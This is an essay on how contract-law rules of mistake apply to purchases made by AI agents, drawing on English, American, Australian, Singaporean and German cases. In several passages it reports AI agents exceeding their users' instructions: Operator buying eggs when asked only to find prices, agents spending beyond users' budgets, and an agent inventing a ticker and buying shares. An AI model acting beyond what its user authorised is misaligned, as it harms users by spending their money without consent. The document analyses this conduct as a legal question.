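# What legal doctrines of mistake suggest for AI agents executing transactions

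## How software makes contracts, and the kinds of mistake that occur

In contract law, the rules on mistake govern agreements that someone entered in error, such as a sale at a price with a misplaced decimal point or an order for a hundred crates that should have been for ten. Judges developed most of these rules for people who bargained in person, by letter or by telegram. AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that can act without a person approving each step, now place orders and make payments too, and some of those orders are wrong. Courts then have to use the old rules to decide whether the deal stands and who pays for the error.

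In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator went further and bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, count the purchase as a real instance of the "errant tool problem", in which an AI agent exceeds its user's wishes. An order like this involves four kinds of party. Fowler is the user, the person for whom the AI agent acts. OpenAI is the provider, the company that builds or supplies the agent. The seller of the eggs is the counterparty. Payment intermediaries, such as a card issuer and a card network, move money from the user's bank account to the seller without knowing what the user asked for.

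### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract forms when one party makes an offer, which is a proposal on definite terms that it is willing to be bound by, and the other party accepts. In an online shop, the customer's order is usually the offer, and the shop accepts by confirming or dispatching the order, though the shop's terms may say that the contract forms at a different point.

Under the objective test, courts decide whether two sides agreed by asking what each side's words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the other. Blackburn J gave the classic English statement of the test in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), that a man who behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing to the other side's terms is bound by them, whatever he really meant. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia enforced the sale of a farm that its owner had written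 out on the back of a restaurant bill. He insisted that he had been joking, but the buyer had good reason to take him seriously.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to compare egg prices, and the agent orders eggs instead. The shop receives an ordinary order from the customer's account, with a working card and a real address, at the price the shop listed. It ships the eggs in reliance on that order and has no way to know that the customer only wanted a comparison. If such a mistake were enough to undo the sale, sellers would bear the risk of errors that only buyers can prevent, and anyone who regretted a purchase could claim to have made one. A mistake that the other party neither knew about nor had reason to notice therefore does not normally release the party who made it from the contract.

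### Contracts that no person reviewed

The objective test depends on conduct, but in an automated purchase there may be no human conduct when the order goes out. Legislatures addressed this problem long before AI agents. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. Section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999 similarly provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in each step an automated system took. The law firm Proskauer concludes that AI agents arguably fit UETA's definition of an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without individual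 review, and so can make enforceable contracts.

These statutes remove only one objection to the contract. UETA's prefatory note says that it is not a general contracting statute. Section 10 covers errors, and the remedy depends on factors such as whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching them. Where that section does not apply, the parties' contract and the general law govern, including the law of mistake. The federal E-SIGN Act upholds a contract that an electronic agent made so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule of attribution, which determines whose act an automated system's output counts as, has to come from other law.

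UETA's notes and comments attribute a program's actions to its user because "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". In 1999 the firm that used an ordering program had often programmed it as well, or at least set its rules. The provider of an AI agent programs it for someone else to use, and Proskauer points out that the provider and the user may want different things. For example, a provider could build its agent to favour a retailer with which it has a deal, even when the user would get better value elsewhere. The comment gives no basis for choosing between the provider's intention and the user's. Proskauer doubts that a conflict of this size would make the provider, rather than the user, bound by the purchase, but expects larger conflicts to make harder cases.

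### Tool, legal agent or open offer

Scholars disagree about why the user should be bound, and the disagreement has consequences for mistakes. One possible basis is agency law, under which one person (the principal) acts through another (the legal agent). Deborah DeMott, who as sole Reporter drafted the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of that law, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that it does not apply. She reasons that agency is a relationship between two persons. The legal agent consents to act for the principal, owes loyalty, submits to control and answers for losses, which requires assets of its own. Software meets none of these conditions, however independently it operates. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the legal agent of neither. Mik's review of the article,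 *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that if an AI agent is a tool, agency law is not needed to hold its user responsible.

Lauren Scholz prefers to borrow from agency law by analogy. In passages that the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes, Scholz proposes to treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which would count as agents when deciding what their principals owe but would not become persons. This approach is attractive because agency law has dealt with loose instructions for centuries. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who asks for a document to go by overnight mail, for up to $100, and does not name a carrier. The legal agent has implied authority to pick any reasonable one, but owes the principal $50 if it spends $150 and the extra is outside that authority. The weak point of the analogy is that an AI agent cannot owe anyone $50. Desai and Riedl (2026)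 reply in a later article that software engineering can meet several of agency law's concerns in other ways, arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human being. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency law, together with the economics of principals and agents, to identify the problems that AI agents raise.

On a strict reading, agency law might release the user from the egg purchase, while the tool view would hold him to it. A human assistant sent to compare prices would have no actual authority to buy. If he bought the eggs anyway, the shop would have to rely on apparent authority, the rule that protects an outsider who reasonably believed, because of something the principal did, that the assistant could act. DeMott thinks apparent authority could be a useful basis for liability even where the "agent" is a tool. Mik disagrees, because the rule presupposes that the outsider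 sees two entities, and someone dealing with a company's shopping bot sees only the company. Likewise, a shop that receives an order from a customer's account sees only the customer, so it might not be able to rely on the rule.

Knowledge is the other point of difference, and it may matter more for mistakes. Agency law treats a principal as knowing the material facts that the legal agent knows. A buyer who knows that a price is wrong often cannot keep the bargain, so if an AI agent's "knowledge" counted as its user's, users could lose bargains over errors they had never seen. DeMott acknowledges that imputing knowledge to users could simplify litigation. Mik is wary of it because the doctrine developed around human memory, and information stored in a neural network's weights is hard to extract.

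Another commentator, Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin also quotes, would avoid asking what software believes. On this view, a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts thereby makes an "open offer" to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Oliver objects that, under the agency view, doctrines such as unilateral mistake (a mistake by only one party) would force judges and juries into a difficult and expensive search for a program's intentions. But the open offer fits a shop that lets software quote its prices much better than it fits a shopper who asked for a price comparison and communicated nothing to the seller. The question of knowledge also remains, since a court that cannot ask what the program knew will ask what some person behind it knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's courts looked to the programmer's knowledge. The programs in that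 case were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, unlike most AI agents.

Both the agency and the open-offer views also raise the worry that users are bound by whatever the software agrees to. Scholz argues that vague instructions cannot supply the objective intent that a contractual promise needs, but this oddly protects the users who took least care over what they asked for. The United Nations model law on automated contracting instead limits users' responsibility for some actions they could not reasonably have expected.

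The tool view has the best support as an account of current law, but it assumes that one can tell whose tool the software is. When an AI agent buys groceries, the name on the payment card settles that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues, however, that when the AI agents of several organisations deal with one another, current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

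### The Ninth Circuit on who acts

An American appeals court has now taken a version of the tool view in a case about computer access. *Amazon v Perplexity* concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity that runs on the user's own machine. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on Amazon's site. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian statute. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

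On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word as meaning a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the comparisons (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing on 18 August (FindLaw 2026), and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place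 (MediaPost 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The ruling does not formally cover contracts. The judges confined it to "access" under the two statutes, on the record before them, and said they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents. Part of their reasoning also would not carry over to contracts. They relied on the rule of lenity, by which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute against liability, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out. That rule would not apply to an ordinary dispute over price. They also relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The law firm WSGR advises providers to avoid such direct connections, since a different design might have changed the result. The design should matter less for contract formation, because the order is placed in the user's name and charged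 to the user's card whichever computer sends it.

A contract court could borrow, as persuasive authority at most, the premise that sophisticated software is still something a person uses, which agrees with DeMott and with UETA's comments. The premise also has a drawback for users, because a shopper who is treated as the one acting may also be the one who breaks the shop's rules. In a footnote, the judges preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon invoked such terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that an unauthorised AI agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed". It also reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law.

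### Five kinds of mistake

Even if the AI agent's order counts as the user's, a mistake may undo the contract. The mistake can occur at several points between the user deciding what they want and the counterparty seeing the order.

| Kind of mistake | Example |
| --- | --- |
| User's slip | The user types 100 instead of 10, and the AI agent orders 100. |
| Garbled transmission | An order for 1.5 tonnes loses its decimal point between two systems and arrives as 15. |
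| Misread instruction | In Proskauer's example, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the AI agent orders 101 two-packs. |
| Faulty program or data | A trading platform loses its feed of market prices, and trades go through at 250 times the market rate. |
| Poor judgement by a system working as designed | An AI agent books a cheap room in Queens for a user whose conference is in lower Manhattan. |

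The counterparty may be unable to tell these mistakes apart, because it receives only an order. They differ in who could have caught the error and in how well the law of mistake fits it. Judges made the rules for cases like a typing slip. The rules hardly fit the room in Queens, because the AI agent booked the hotel, date and price it had selected. A court would probably see an unwise purchase, which ordinarily has no remedy.

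Misreading, fault and poor judgement are hard to tell apart in AI agents, because one model reads the instruction, forms the plan and places the order. In a hypothetical from Proskauer, a user asks for shares in an unlisted company, and the model invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in whatever company has it. That error could count as any of the three, and running the system again may not reproduce it. Such failures are also too common to treat as rare malfunctions. Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which AI agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, rising toward 20% when the user set a mid-range budget.

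### Void and voidable

A mistake can make a contract void or voidable. A void contract never had any effect, while a voidable one stands until the party entitled to cancel it does so. That party can lose the right to cancel by carrying on with the deal after discovering the mistake or by waiting too long. English courts treat a contract as void when one side knew that the other was mistaken about a term, whereas American courts generally treat it as voidable.

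Whether a contract is void or voidable often makes little difference between the original two parties, since either way each side normally has to give back what it received. The distinction matters when the buyer has resold the goods. Suppose a shop sells a camera for a tenth of its proper price to a buyer who spots the error and resells it within the hour to someone who suspects nothing. If the first sale was void, the buyer never owned the camera, and the shop can normally recover it from the second buyer. If the sale was only voidable and the shop had not yet cancelled it, the second buyer keeps the camera and the shop has only a claim against the first. An AI agent can buy and resell in seconds, so a seller with a voidable contract may lose its chance to recover the goods before any of its staff have looked at the order.

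## Hare skins priced by the pound: when one party's mistake undoes a contract

*Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939) is the standard English case on a buyer who accepts a price he knows is a mistake. Colin & Shields, a London hide merchant, had been negotiating to sell Argentine hare skins to Louis-Levie Hartog, a Belgian furrier. In their talks and letters, the two sides had always priced the skins per piece, as the trade generally did. On 3 November the firm quoted 10d (ten old pence) per piece for winter hares. On 23 November it sent a written offer that priced the skins by weight instead, with 10,000 winter hares at 10d per pound, 10,000 half hares at 6d and 10,000 summer hares at 5d. Hartog accepted, and later sued for the profit he would have made at those prices.

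According to the offer, a hundred winter skins weighed 16 kilograms, or about 0.35 lb (160 grams) per skin. At 10d per lb, a winter skin cost about 3.5d, roughly a third of the price the firm had quoted twenty days earlier. Singleton J, who tried the case, used rounder figures of 3d for a winter hare, 2d for a half hare and 1d for a summer hare. On those figures, the 30,000 skins came to 60,000d, or £250 at 240 pence to the pound sterling. If the offer had been priced per piece, as the sellers intended, the total would have been 210,000d, or £875.

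Singleton J accepted that the price of winter hares had at some time fallen to 9d, but thought that nobody could receive an offer at 3d without "the gravest doubts". As a sign of good faith, Hartog pointed out that he had resold the skins the same day to a Mr Caytan at 11d per lb. Caytan could not say what the total price had been, and the judge suspected that the two men were splitting the gain. He found that Hartog had known of the mistake, and ruled for the sellers. Lawyers call this "snapping up" an offer, which means accepting it to profit from what one knows or suspects to be an error. Kull, in *Unilateral Mistake* (1992), cites a similar American case from 1947, in which a seller of raisins confirmed a price of 10 cents per 25-pound box when he meant 10 cents per pound.

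### Why there was no agreement

The clear wording of the written offer was not enough for Hartog to win. Under the objective test, as Blackburn J stated it, he also had to believe in the apparent agreement and make the contract "upon that belief". He did not believe that the sellers were agreeing to 10d per pound, so there was no reason to ignore what they had privately intended. They had meant 10d per piece and he was claiming skins at 10d per pound, so the two sides had never agreed on a price and there was no sale.

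Aikens J set out the same reasoning in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a shipping case discussed below. He preferred to say that in such a case "there was never a contract at all" rather than that the contract is void.

Cartwright (2009), in *Unilateral Mistake in the English Courts*, takes the established English rule to cover constructive as well as actual knowledge, so it may be enough that the buyer had reason to know of the mistake. Singleton J found that Hartog really knew, but he also said that Hartog could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' intention. A law firm's note on settlement offers, excerpted in vLex's *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, states the test in the same way. In Singapore, actual knowledge makes the contract void, while constructive knowledge can at most make it voidable.

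Cartwright also argues that the buyer may still be bound. A buyer who says "I accept" knowing that the seller means 10d per piece cannot have the skins at 10d per pound, but the seller may be able to hold him to 10d per piece. On that view, Hartog risked owing £875 for skins he had hoped to get for £250.

### Mistakes that the other side may keep quiet about

The rule covers mistakes about what the contract says, but not a mistaken belief about the world that led someone to agree, even when the other side knows the belief is wrong.

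English courts take this limit from *Smith v Hughes* (1871). Smith, a farmer, showed a sample of oats to Hughes, a racehorse trainer, who agreed to buy forty to fifty quarters of them. Hughes thought they were old oats, the only kind his horses could eat. They were new oats, and after the first sixteen quarters arrived he refused to pay. The trial judge told the jury to find for Hughes if Smith had known that Hughes believed the oats were old, and the jury did so. The Court of Queen's Bench ordered a new trial, because that direction ran together two different beliefs that Hughes might have held:

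- He might have believed that the oats were old. That is a mistake about the oats, and Smith had no duty to correct it.
- He might have believed that Smith was promising him old oats. That is a mistake about a term of the contract, and if Smith knew of it he could not hold Hughes to a contract without the promise.

Blackburn J compared this to the difference between a buyer who believes a horse is sound and one who believes the seller has warranted that it is sound. A seller who stays silent about the first mistake commits no legal wrong, he said, "whatever may be the case in a court of morals". Cockburn CJ gave the example of a buyer who knows there is a mine under an estate when the owner does not. The sale would stand, although a person of high honour might tell the owner about the mine.

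In *Statoil*, Louis Dreyfus had bought a cargo of liquefied petroleum gas from Statoil, which was claiming demurrage, the charge for keeping a ship beyond the time allowed for unloading. Statoil's analyst misread the papers and calculated the claim as though unloading had finished on 13 October 2006, when it had finished on 24 October. The parties settled for a little over $100,000. A later settlement based on the correct date came to nearly $540,000. Dreyfus's negotiator had noticed the error, discussed it with his colleagues and decided to wait and see whether Statoil would notice too.

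Aikens J held that the first settlement was binding. The date had affected the sum Statoil asked for, but the parties had not made it a term, and both had meant to settle for the sum they agreed. Statoil also asked him to cancel the settlement under equity, the more discretionary rules that English judges apply alongside the common law. He held that no such power existed for a mistake of this kind, and said he would not have used it for Statoil anyway because its analyst had been careless. Statoil recovered the money only because the judge also held that the second settlement had replaced the first.

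The result would probably have been different if Dreyfus had said anything to confirm the wrong date. English courts readily cancel a contract when one side induced the other to sign it with a false statement, even an innocent one. They are much more reluctant to make people volunteer information, and they expect a party who relies on a fact to ask for a promise about it.

Cartwright accepts that *Statoil* follows the authorities but doubts that the rule is right for everyone. He argues that commercial parties can look after themselves, but that it is less obvious that people in general should be free to exploit a mistake they know is fundamental. He points to the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code by legal scholars, under which a party can escape a contract because of a mistake of fact that the other party knew about, unless the mistake was inexcusable or the mistaken party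 bore the risk of it. The code might not have helped Statoil, because its analyst had been so careless.

Kull defends the traditional distinction with an Illinois dispute in which either kind of mistake could have occurred. A shop had marked a 1968 baseball card "1200/", and an inexperienced clerk sold it for $12 to a twelve-year-old collector who owned some 40,000 cards. The owner sued, saying he had been asking $1,200, about what the card was worth. The parties settled just before the judge was due to rule, agreeing to auction the card for charity. If the boy knew that the owner was not offering the card at $12, there was no contract at that price. But suppose the owner had priced the card at $12 himself because he had no idea what it was worth. His loss would be just as large and his mistake just as plain to the boy, yet the sale would stand. Kull thinks this is a sensible compromise because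 it keeps people from being bound to prices they never agreed to, lets others take them at their word in most cases, and costs little to administer.

### Australia, the United States and Germany

Australia's leading case also involved a mistake about the unit of price. According to Case Judgments' *Taylor v Johnson (1983)*, Johnson offered to sell Taylor about ten acres for $15,000, and later said she had believed the documents said $15,000 per acre, or about $150,000 in all. The High Court of Australia let her out of the contract, but on narrower grounds than an English court would have used. The majority's test, quoted in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Taylor v Johnson [1983] HCA 5* (1983), requires a serious mistake about a fundamental term of a written contract. The other party must be aware of circumstances that indicate such a mistake, and must also deliberately set out to keep the mistaken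 party from discovering it. It is unclear whether a buyer's silence alone would meet that last requirement. The remedy also differs, since the contract is voidable rather than void.

In the United States, courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Section 153 allows a party to cancel a contract because of its own mistake about "a basic assumption" on which it made the contract, if the mistake has a material effect on the exchange. According to Varsity Tutors, a bar examination guide, it must also be true either that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

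The last alternative has no equivalent in *Hartog*, because it can release someone from a contract even when the counterparty is innocent. Relief then depends largely on whether the counterparty has already acted on the deal. Kull notes that American courts have sometimes cancelled a contract in such cases when the other side had not yet relied on it, but he dislikes the reasoning in section 153. The first Restatement, of 1932, allowed almost no relief for one party's mistake. In his view, the second uses the doctrine to police whether bargains are fair, when its proper purpose was to check that people had consented to them.

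Section 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* limits this relief by listing when a party bears the risk of its own mistake. A party bears the risk when the contract assigns it to that party, or when the party knew that it had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treated that knowledge as enough. A court can also place the risk on a party when that is reasonable in the circumstances.

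German law lets a mistaken party withdraw even if the other side did not know of the mistake. Under section 119 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a person can withdraw a declaration, such as an offer, if he was mistaken about its content or did not intend to make a declaration with that content. He must show that he would not have made it had he known the facts and considered them rationally. Section 120 applies the same rule to a declaration that a person or system garbled in transmission. The mistaken party must act promptly once he discovers the error (section 121) and must pay the other side's reliance loss, which is what it spent or gave up because it trusted that the contract was valid (section 122). That sum cannot exceed what the contract was worth to the other side, and he owes nothing if the other side knew or ought to have known of the mistake.

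German law also distinguishes mistakes about terms from mistaken reasons. Rüfner (2014), in *Introduction to German Law*, illustrates this with two orders for sixty eggs. One buyer orders three score of eggs, believing that a score is ten. He has misunderstood his own order, so he can withdraw it. The other buyer wants eggs for Easter but has the date wrong by a week. He ordered what he meant to order, so he has to take the eggs. An important exception is section 119(2), which treats a mistake about the significant characteristics of a person or thing as a mistake about content.

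*Mistake*, an entry in the Max-EuP encyclopedia of European private law, says that, as a very broad generalisation, English law puts more weight on the security of transactions, while continental systems cancel contracts more readily and typically make the mistaken party compensate the other. The counterparty's knowledge of the mistake determines whether there is a contract in England and who pays for the cancellation in Germany.

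### One typing error under four systems

Suppose a wholesaler means to offer 1,000 kilograms of coffee beans at £20 per kilogram but types £12. A coffee roaster accepts and spends £300 on a van to collect them. The next morning the wholesaler notices the error and refuses to deliver, since it would receive £8,000 less than it intended. In the last row, the wholesaler instead typed the price it meant but was wrong about the market.

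| What the roaster knew | England | Australia | United States (Restatement) | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It knew that £12 was a slip and kept quiet | No contract | Wholesaler can cancel if the roaster deliberately kept it from finding out | Wholesaler can cancel unless it bears the risk | Wholesaler can withdraw and pays nothing |
| It did not notice, but earlier emails had said £20 | Probably no contract | Probably binding | Wholesaler can cancel unless it bears the risk | Wholesaler can withdraw and pays nothing |
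| It had no reason to suspect a slip | Binding | Binding | Binding unless enforcement would be unconscionable | Wholesaler can withdraw but pays the £300 |
| It knew that the wholesaler meant £12 only because it wrongly thought the market had fallen | Binding | Probably binding | Usually binding | Binding |

The legal systems disagree most about the innocent roaster. German law gives the roaster its £300 back but not the £8,000 bargain. An American court might reach a similar result if it thought the loss harsh enough, and the roaster's small outlay would help the wholesaler's case.

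They largely agree on the last row, but only because the mistake concerned the market price. If the wholesaler had charged £12 because it thought the beans were a lower grade, section 119(2) would probably let it withdraw in Germany. It might also be able to withdraw under the Restatement, since the grade could count as a basic assumption and the roaster knew the truth. The sale would still stand in England.

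### An AI agent that misreads the market

The same confusion can lead an AI agent to make either kind of mistake. Suppose a bakery tells its AI agent to buy 1,000 kilograms of hazelnuts at the market price, which is £6 per kilogram.

In one version, the agent retrieves the right price of £6 per kilogram but enters "6" on an auction site that takes bids per pound. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the bakery has bid £13.23 per kilogram. In the other version, the site takes bids per kilogram, but the agent misreads the published £6 as a price per pound, converts it, and bids £13.23. Either way, the bakery has offered about £13,230 for £6,000 worth of nuts. A seller who knows the market sees that something has gone wrong and accepts at once.

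An English court would probably release the bakery from the first bid and hold it to the second. The first bid misstated the price the agent meant to offer, as in *Hartog*, except that here the buyer mixed up the units. The second bid stated the price the agent had calculated, but the agent chose that price for a mistaken reason, as in *Statoil*. The German code suggests the same result if one considers only what the agent did. The bakery has a better chance of escaping the second bid under section 153, because misreading a price report is a mistake of fact and the seller had reason to know of it. But Varsity Tutors notes that errors about value generally do not qualify. The seller could also argue that a bakery which let its agent bid on one unchecked report knew that its information was limited and treated it as enough.

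The seller cannot tell which of the two errors occurred, so the case would depend on the bakery's records. A log showing that the agent had worked out a price of £6 per kilogram before bidding would be good evidence of a mistake about a term. An explanation the model wrote after the dispute began would be much weaker evidence, because the bakery has an obvious interest in one answer.

There is also a case for judging the mistake by what the bakery intended rather than by what its agent calculated. In the baseball card dispute the clerk meant to charge $12, but Kull treats the sale as a mistake about a term, because the offer was the owner's and the owner was asking $1,200. By the same reasoning, if the bakery had told its agent to pay no more than £7, a seller who knew of that limit could not enforce a bid of £13.23, whichever error produced it. But sellers rarely know a buyer's limit, and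 an instruction to buy "at the market price" is more ambiguous. The bakery would say it meant to pay £6, the market price, while the seller would say the bakery had left the figure to its agent and so meant to pay whatever the agent bid.

German law has a rule for each of these positions. If the AI agent is like a messenger, section 120 could let the bakery withdraw even the second bid, on the ground that the agent passed on the bakery's instruction incorrectly. If it is more like a legal agent, the mistakes that count under section 166 are mainly those of whoever made the declaration, and the second bid contained only a mistaken reason. An agent that works out the price itself is hard to call a messenger, so the seller's position seems stronger.

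The bakery could avoid much of this argument by wording its bid differently. If its agent offers "today's published market price" instead of a figure, that price becomes a term of the contract, and the bakery owes £6 per kilogram even if the agent misread the report.

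## Laser printers at S$66: obvious pricing errors online

A website shows a wrong price to every visitor, and its software can confirm every order before anyone at the shop notices, whereas a pricing mistake at a till usually loses money on one sale. In the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), an online retailer had taken orders for 4,086 laser printers at S$66 each when the real price was S$3,854. Phang (2005), in *Contract Formation and Mistake in Cyberspace*, calls the case probably the first on internet mistake.

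The error came from a training session on 8 January 2003, when staff of a related company were learning to use a template that changed prices on several websites at once. They practised with made-up figures on the product number of a real Hewlett-Packard colour laser printer. At about 3.36 pm one of them, Samuel Teo, uploaded the template to a live website instead of the test site, and the software copied its contents to two more. The printer's description became "55", its retail price 66 and its price for corporate customers 77. Nobody at the company noticed for nearly five days, until a prospective customer telephoned on the morning of 13 January to ask whether the company knew about the price. Staff then took the listing down.

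By then 784 people had placed orders. Filling them all would have brought the seller about S$15.5 million less than its normal price. The seller refused, and only six of the buyers sued. They were friends and business associates in their late twenties and early thirties. In the early hours of 13 January they had ordered 1,606 printers for S$105,996, which would have cost S$6,189,524 at the normal price.

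### What the buyers knew

All six said they had thought the price was a good deal and had not realised it was a mistake. Their messages made this hard to believe. Chwee Kin Keong heard about the printers in an online chat with a friend, who said he thought the price was wrong. Chwee replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". The friend also told him such printers sold for at least S$3,000 to S$4,000. Chwee ordered a hundred at about 2.05 am. An hour later he emailed 54 friends and business contacts, saying he did not know whether the price was an error or whether HP would honour it, and adding "No harm trying right?"

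The others had searched the web. Before his first order, Mark Yeow found that the printer usually sold for about US$2,000. He then ordered 760. Tan Wei Teck, who ordered 180, said he wanted to be sure that the offer was "genuine". The buyers said they were only working out their potential resale profit. The judge, V K Rajah JC, answered that nobody could calculate that profit without knowing the true market price, and that anyone who knew it would have seen the mistake.

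An AI agent might also give two of the buyers' excuses. Ow Eng Hwee, who ordered 136 printers, said that seeing the same price on the seller's other website had reassured him. But a single upload had changed the price on both sites, so the second site was not an independent check. Malcolm Tan, a lawyer who ordered 100, said he had at first assumed the seller was clearing stock of an obsolete model, and the judge asked what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

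The sixth buyer, Yeow Kinn Oei, left the order to his brother Mark. Mark woke him at about 3 am and told him about the printers. Yeow Kinn Oei asked him to order some, without saying how many, and Mark ordered 330. Rajah JC held that Mark had acted as his brother's legal agent, so Yeow Kinn Oei could not plead ignorance of what Mark knew. A user who gives an AI agent a loose instruction and goes to bed is in a similar position. However, Mark was a person, and if DeMott is right that agency law does not apply to software, this part of the decision may not apply to that user.

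### Why the confirmations did not save the sale

Within minutes of each order, the seller's system sent an email headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation from HP online". Rajah JC rejected the seller's argument that these emails were not acceptances because they also said "call to enquire" beside the word "availability". The seller had deliberately avoided the phrase "subject to stock availability", and had set no limit on quantities, because it wanted to attract orders. It also could not disown the emails on the ground that a program had written them. "It was the defendant's computer system," he said. "The defendant programmed the software." He concluded that, judged objectively, the seller had accepted every order.

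Rajah JC still held that the contracts were void, following the hare skins case, because he found that all six buyers had known of the error or at least believed there was one. The confirmation emails gave them no reason to think that anyone at the company had looked at S$66 and meant it, since the system would have sent the same email at any price. The seller's carelessness did not count against it, because most mistakes involve some carelessness.

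Rajah JC would have reached the same result if the buyers merely ought to have known about the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2005, but on the narrower rule that a contract is void only if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. A buyer who suspected a mistake and deliberately avoided finding out counts as knowing. If the buyer merely ought to have known, a court can cancel the contract only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

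### Buyers who had not noticed

In the California Supreme Court case *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the trial court had found that the buyer did not know the advertised price was a mistake. A Lexus dealer had asked a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model at $25,995. The newspaper inserted the new price but left the 1995 car in place, although the dealer wanted $37,995 for it. The buyer, Brian Donovan, had seen other 1995 Jaguars for $8,000 to $10,000 more. But this one had high mileage, worn tyres and apparent rust, and a salesperson told him that a Lexus dealer might charge less for a Jaguar than a Jaguar dealer would.

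American courts usually treat an advertisement as an invitation for customers to make offers. Here the court treated this one as an offer, because a California statute requires car dealers to sell a car at its advertised price, and readers could reasonably expect the dealer to be bound. Donovan accepted the offer by tendering the money.

The dealer nevertheless did not have to honor the contract. The court adopted section 153 of the Restatement and found that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable, even though Donovan was innocent. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000, while Donovan would have gained $12,000 for visiting the dealership and offering to pay. The dealer had failed to check the newspaper's proof, but this was ordinary negligence, which was not enough to make it bear the risk. The dealer's prompt explanation of the error and its offer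 to pay for Donovan's fuel and time also helped its case.

Two of the six judges dissented, partly because the dealer had never asked for this remedy and the parties had never argued about whether enforcement would be unconscionable. Werdegar J thought the economic effect on the dealer would probably have been slight. This objection is reasonable, since $9,000 is a modest loss for a car dealership. The majority's reasoning would also let sellers out of contracts over many mistakes that their customers could not have noticed.

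In January 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a pricing error made by software. An employee of an online computer shop had entered a price of €2,650 for a Sony notebook in the firm's stock system, but when a program transferred the price to the website's database, it became €245. A customer ordered the notebook, the shop's system confirmed the order, and the shop delivered it. The court treated the error as equivalent to a slip in making the declaration, because the employee had chosen the right price and the software had changed it before the customer saw it. The shop could therefore withdraw from the sale and recover the notebook by refunding the price, whether or not the customer had noticed the error.

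That reasoning would not necessarily help a shop that lets software set its prices. If a pricing program had calculated €245 from bad cost data, the website would have shown the price the program set. German courts generally treat such a miscalculation as a mistaken reason for setting the price, so the shop could not withdraw.

### Whether a percentage marks an obvious error

| Goods | Price quoted | Price intended | Discount | Did the buyer know? | Result |
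| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser printer (Singapore) | S$66 | S$3,854 | 98.3% | Yes | No contract |
| Notebook (Germany) | €245 | €2,650 | 90.8% | Did not matter | Seller could withdraw |
| Winter hare skin (England) | About 3.5d | 10d | About 65% | Yes | No contract |
| Used Jaguar (California) | $25,995 | $37,995 | 31.6% | No | Seller could cancel |

None of these courts set a threshold for when an error becomes obvious, so the cases don't establish that it lies between 32% and 65%. The California judges cited earlier cases in which errors of 6% to 28% were large enough to matter, but those percentages measured how badly the mistake hurt the party who made it. They are weak evidence of whether the other side could have spotted it. In one of the cases, a contractor bid about 7% too little on work for a school district. The district asked him whether his figures were right and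 he said they were, so it had no reason to know of the error, but the court still released him.

Whether a price is obviously wrong depends on how often sellers charge it on purpose. Suppose 10,000 winter coats are on sale online at 90% off in late January, and ten of those prices are errors. The chance that any one coat's price is a mistake is one in a thousand. Now suppose 100 new business printers are listed at 90% off, and 95 of those prices are errors. Someone buying one of these printers should assume the price is a mistake, even though the discount is the same.

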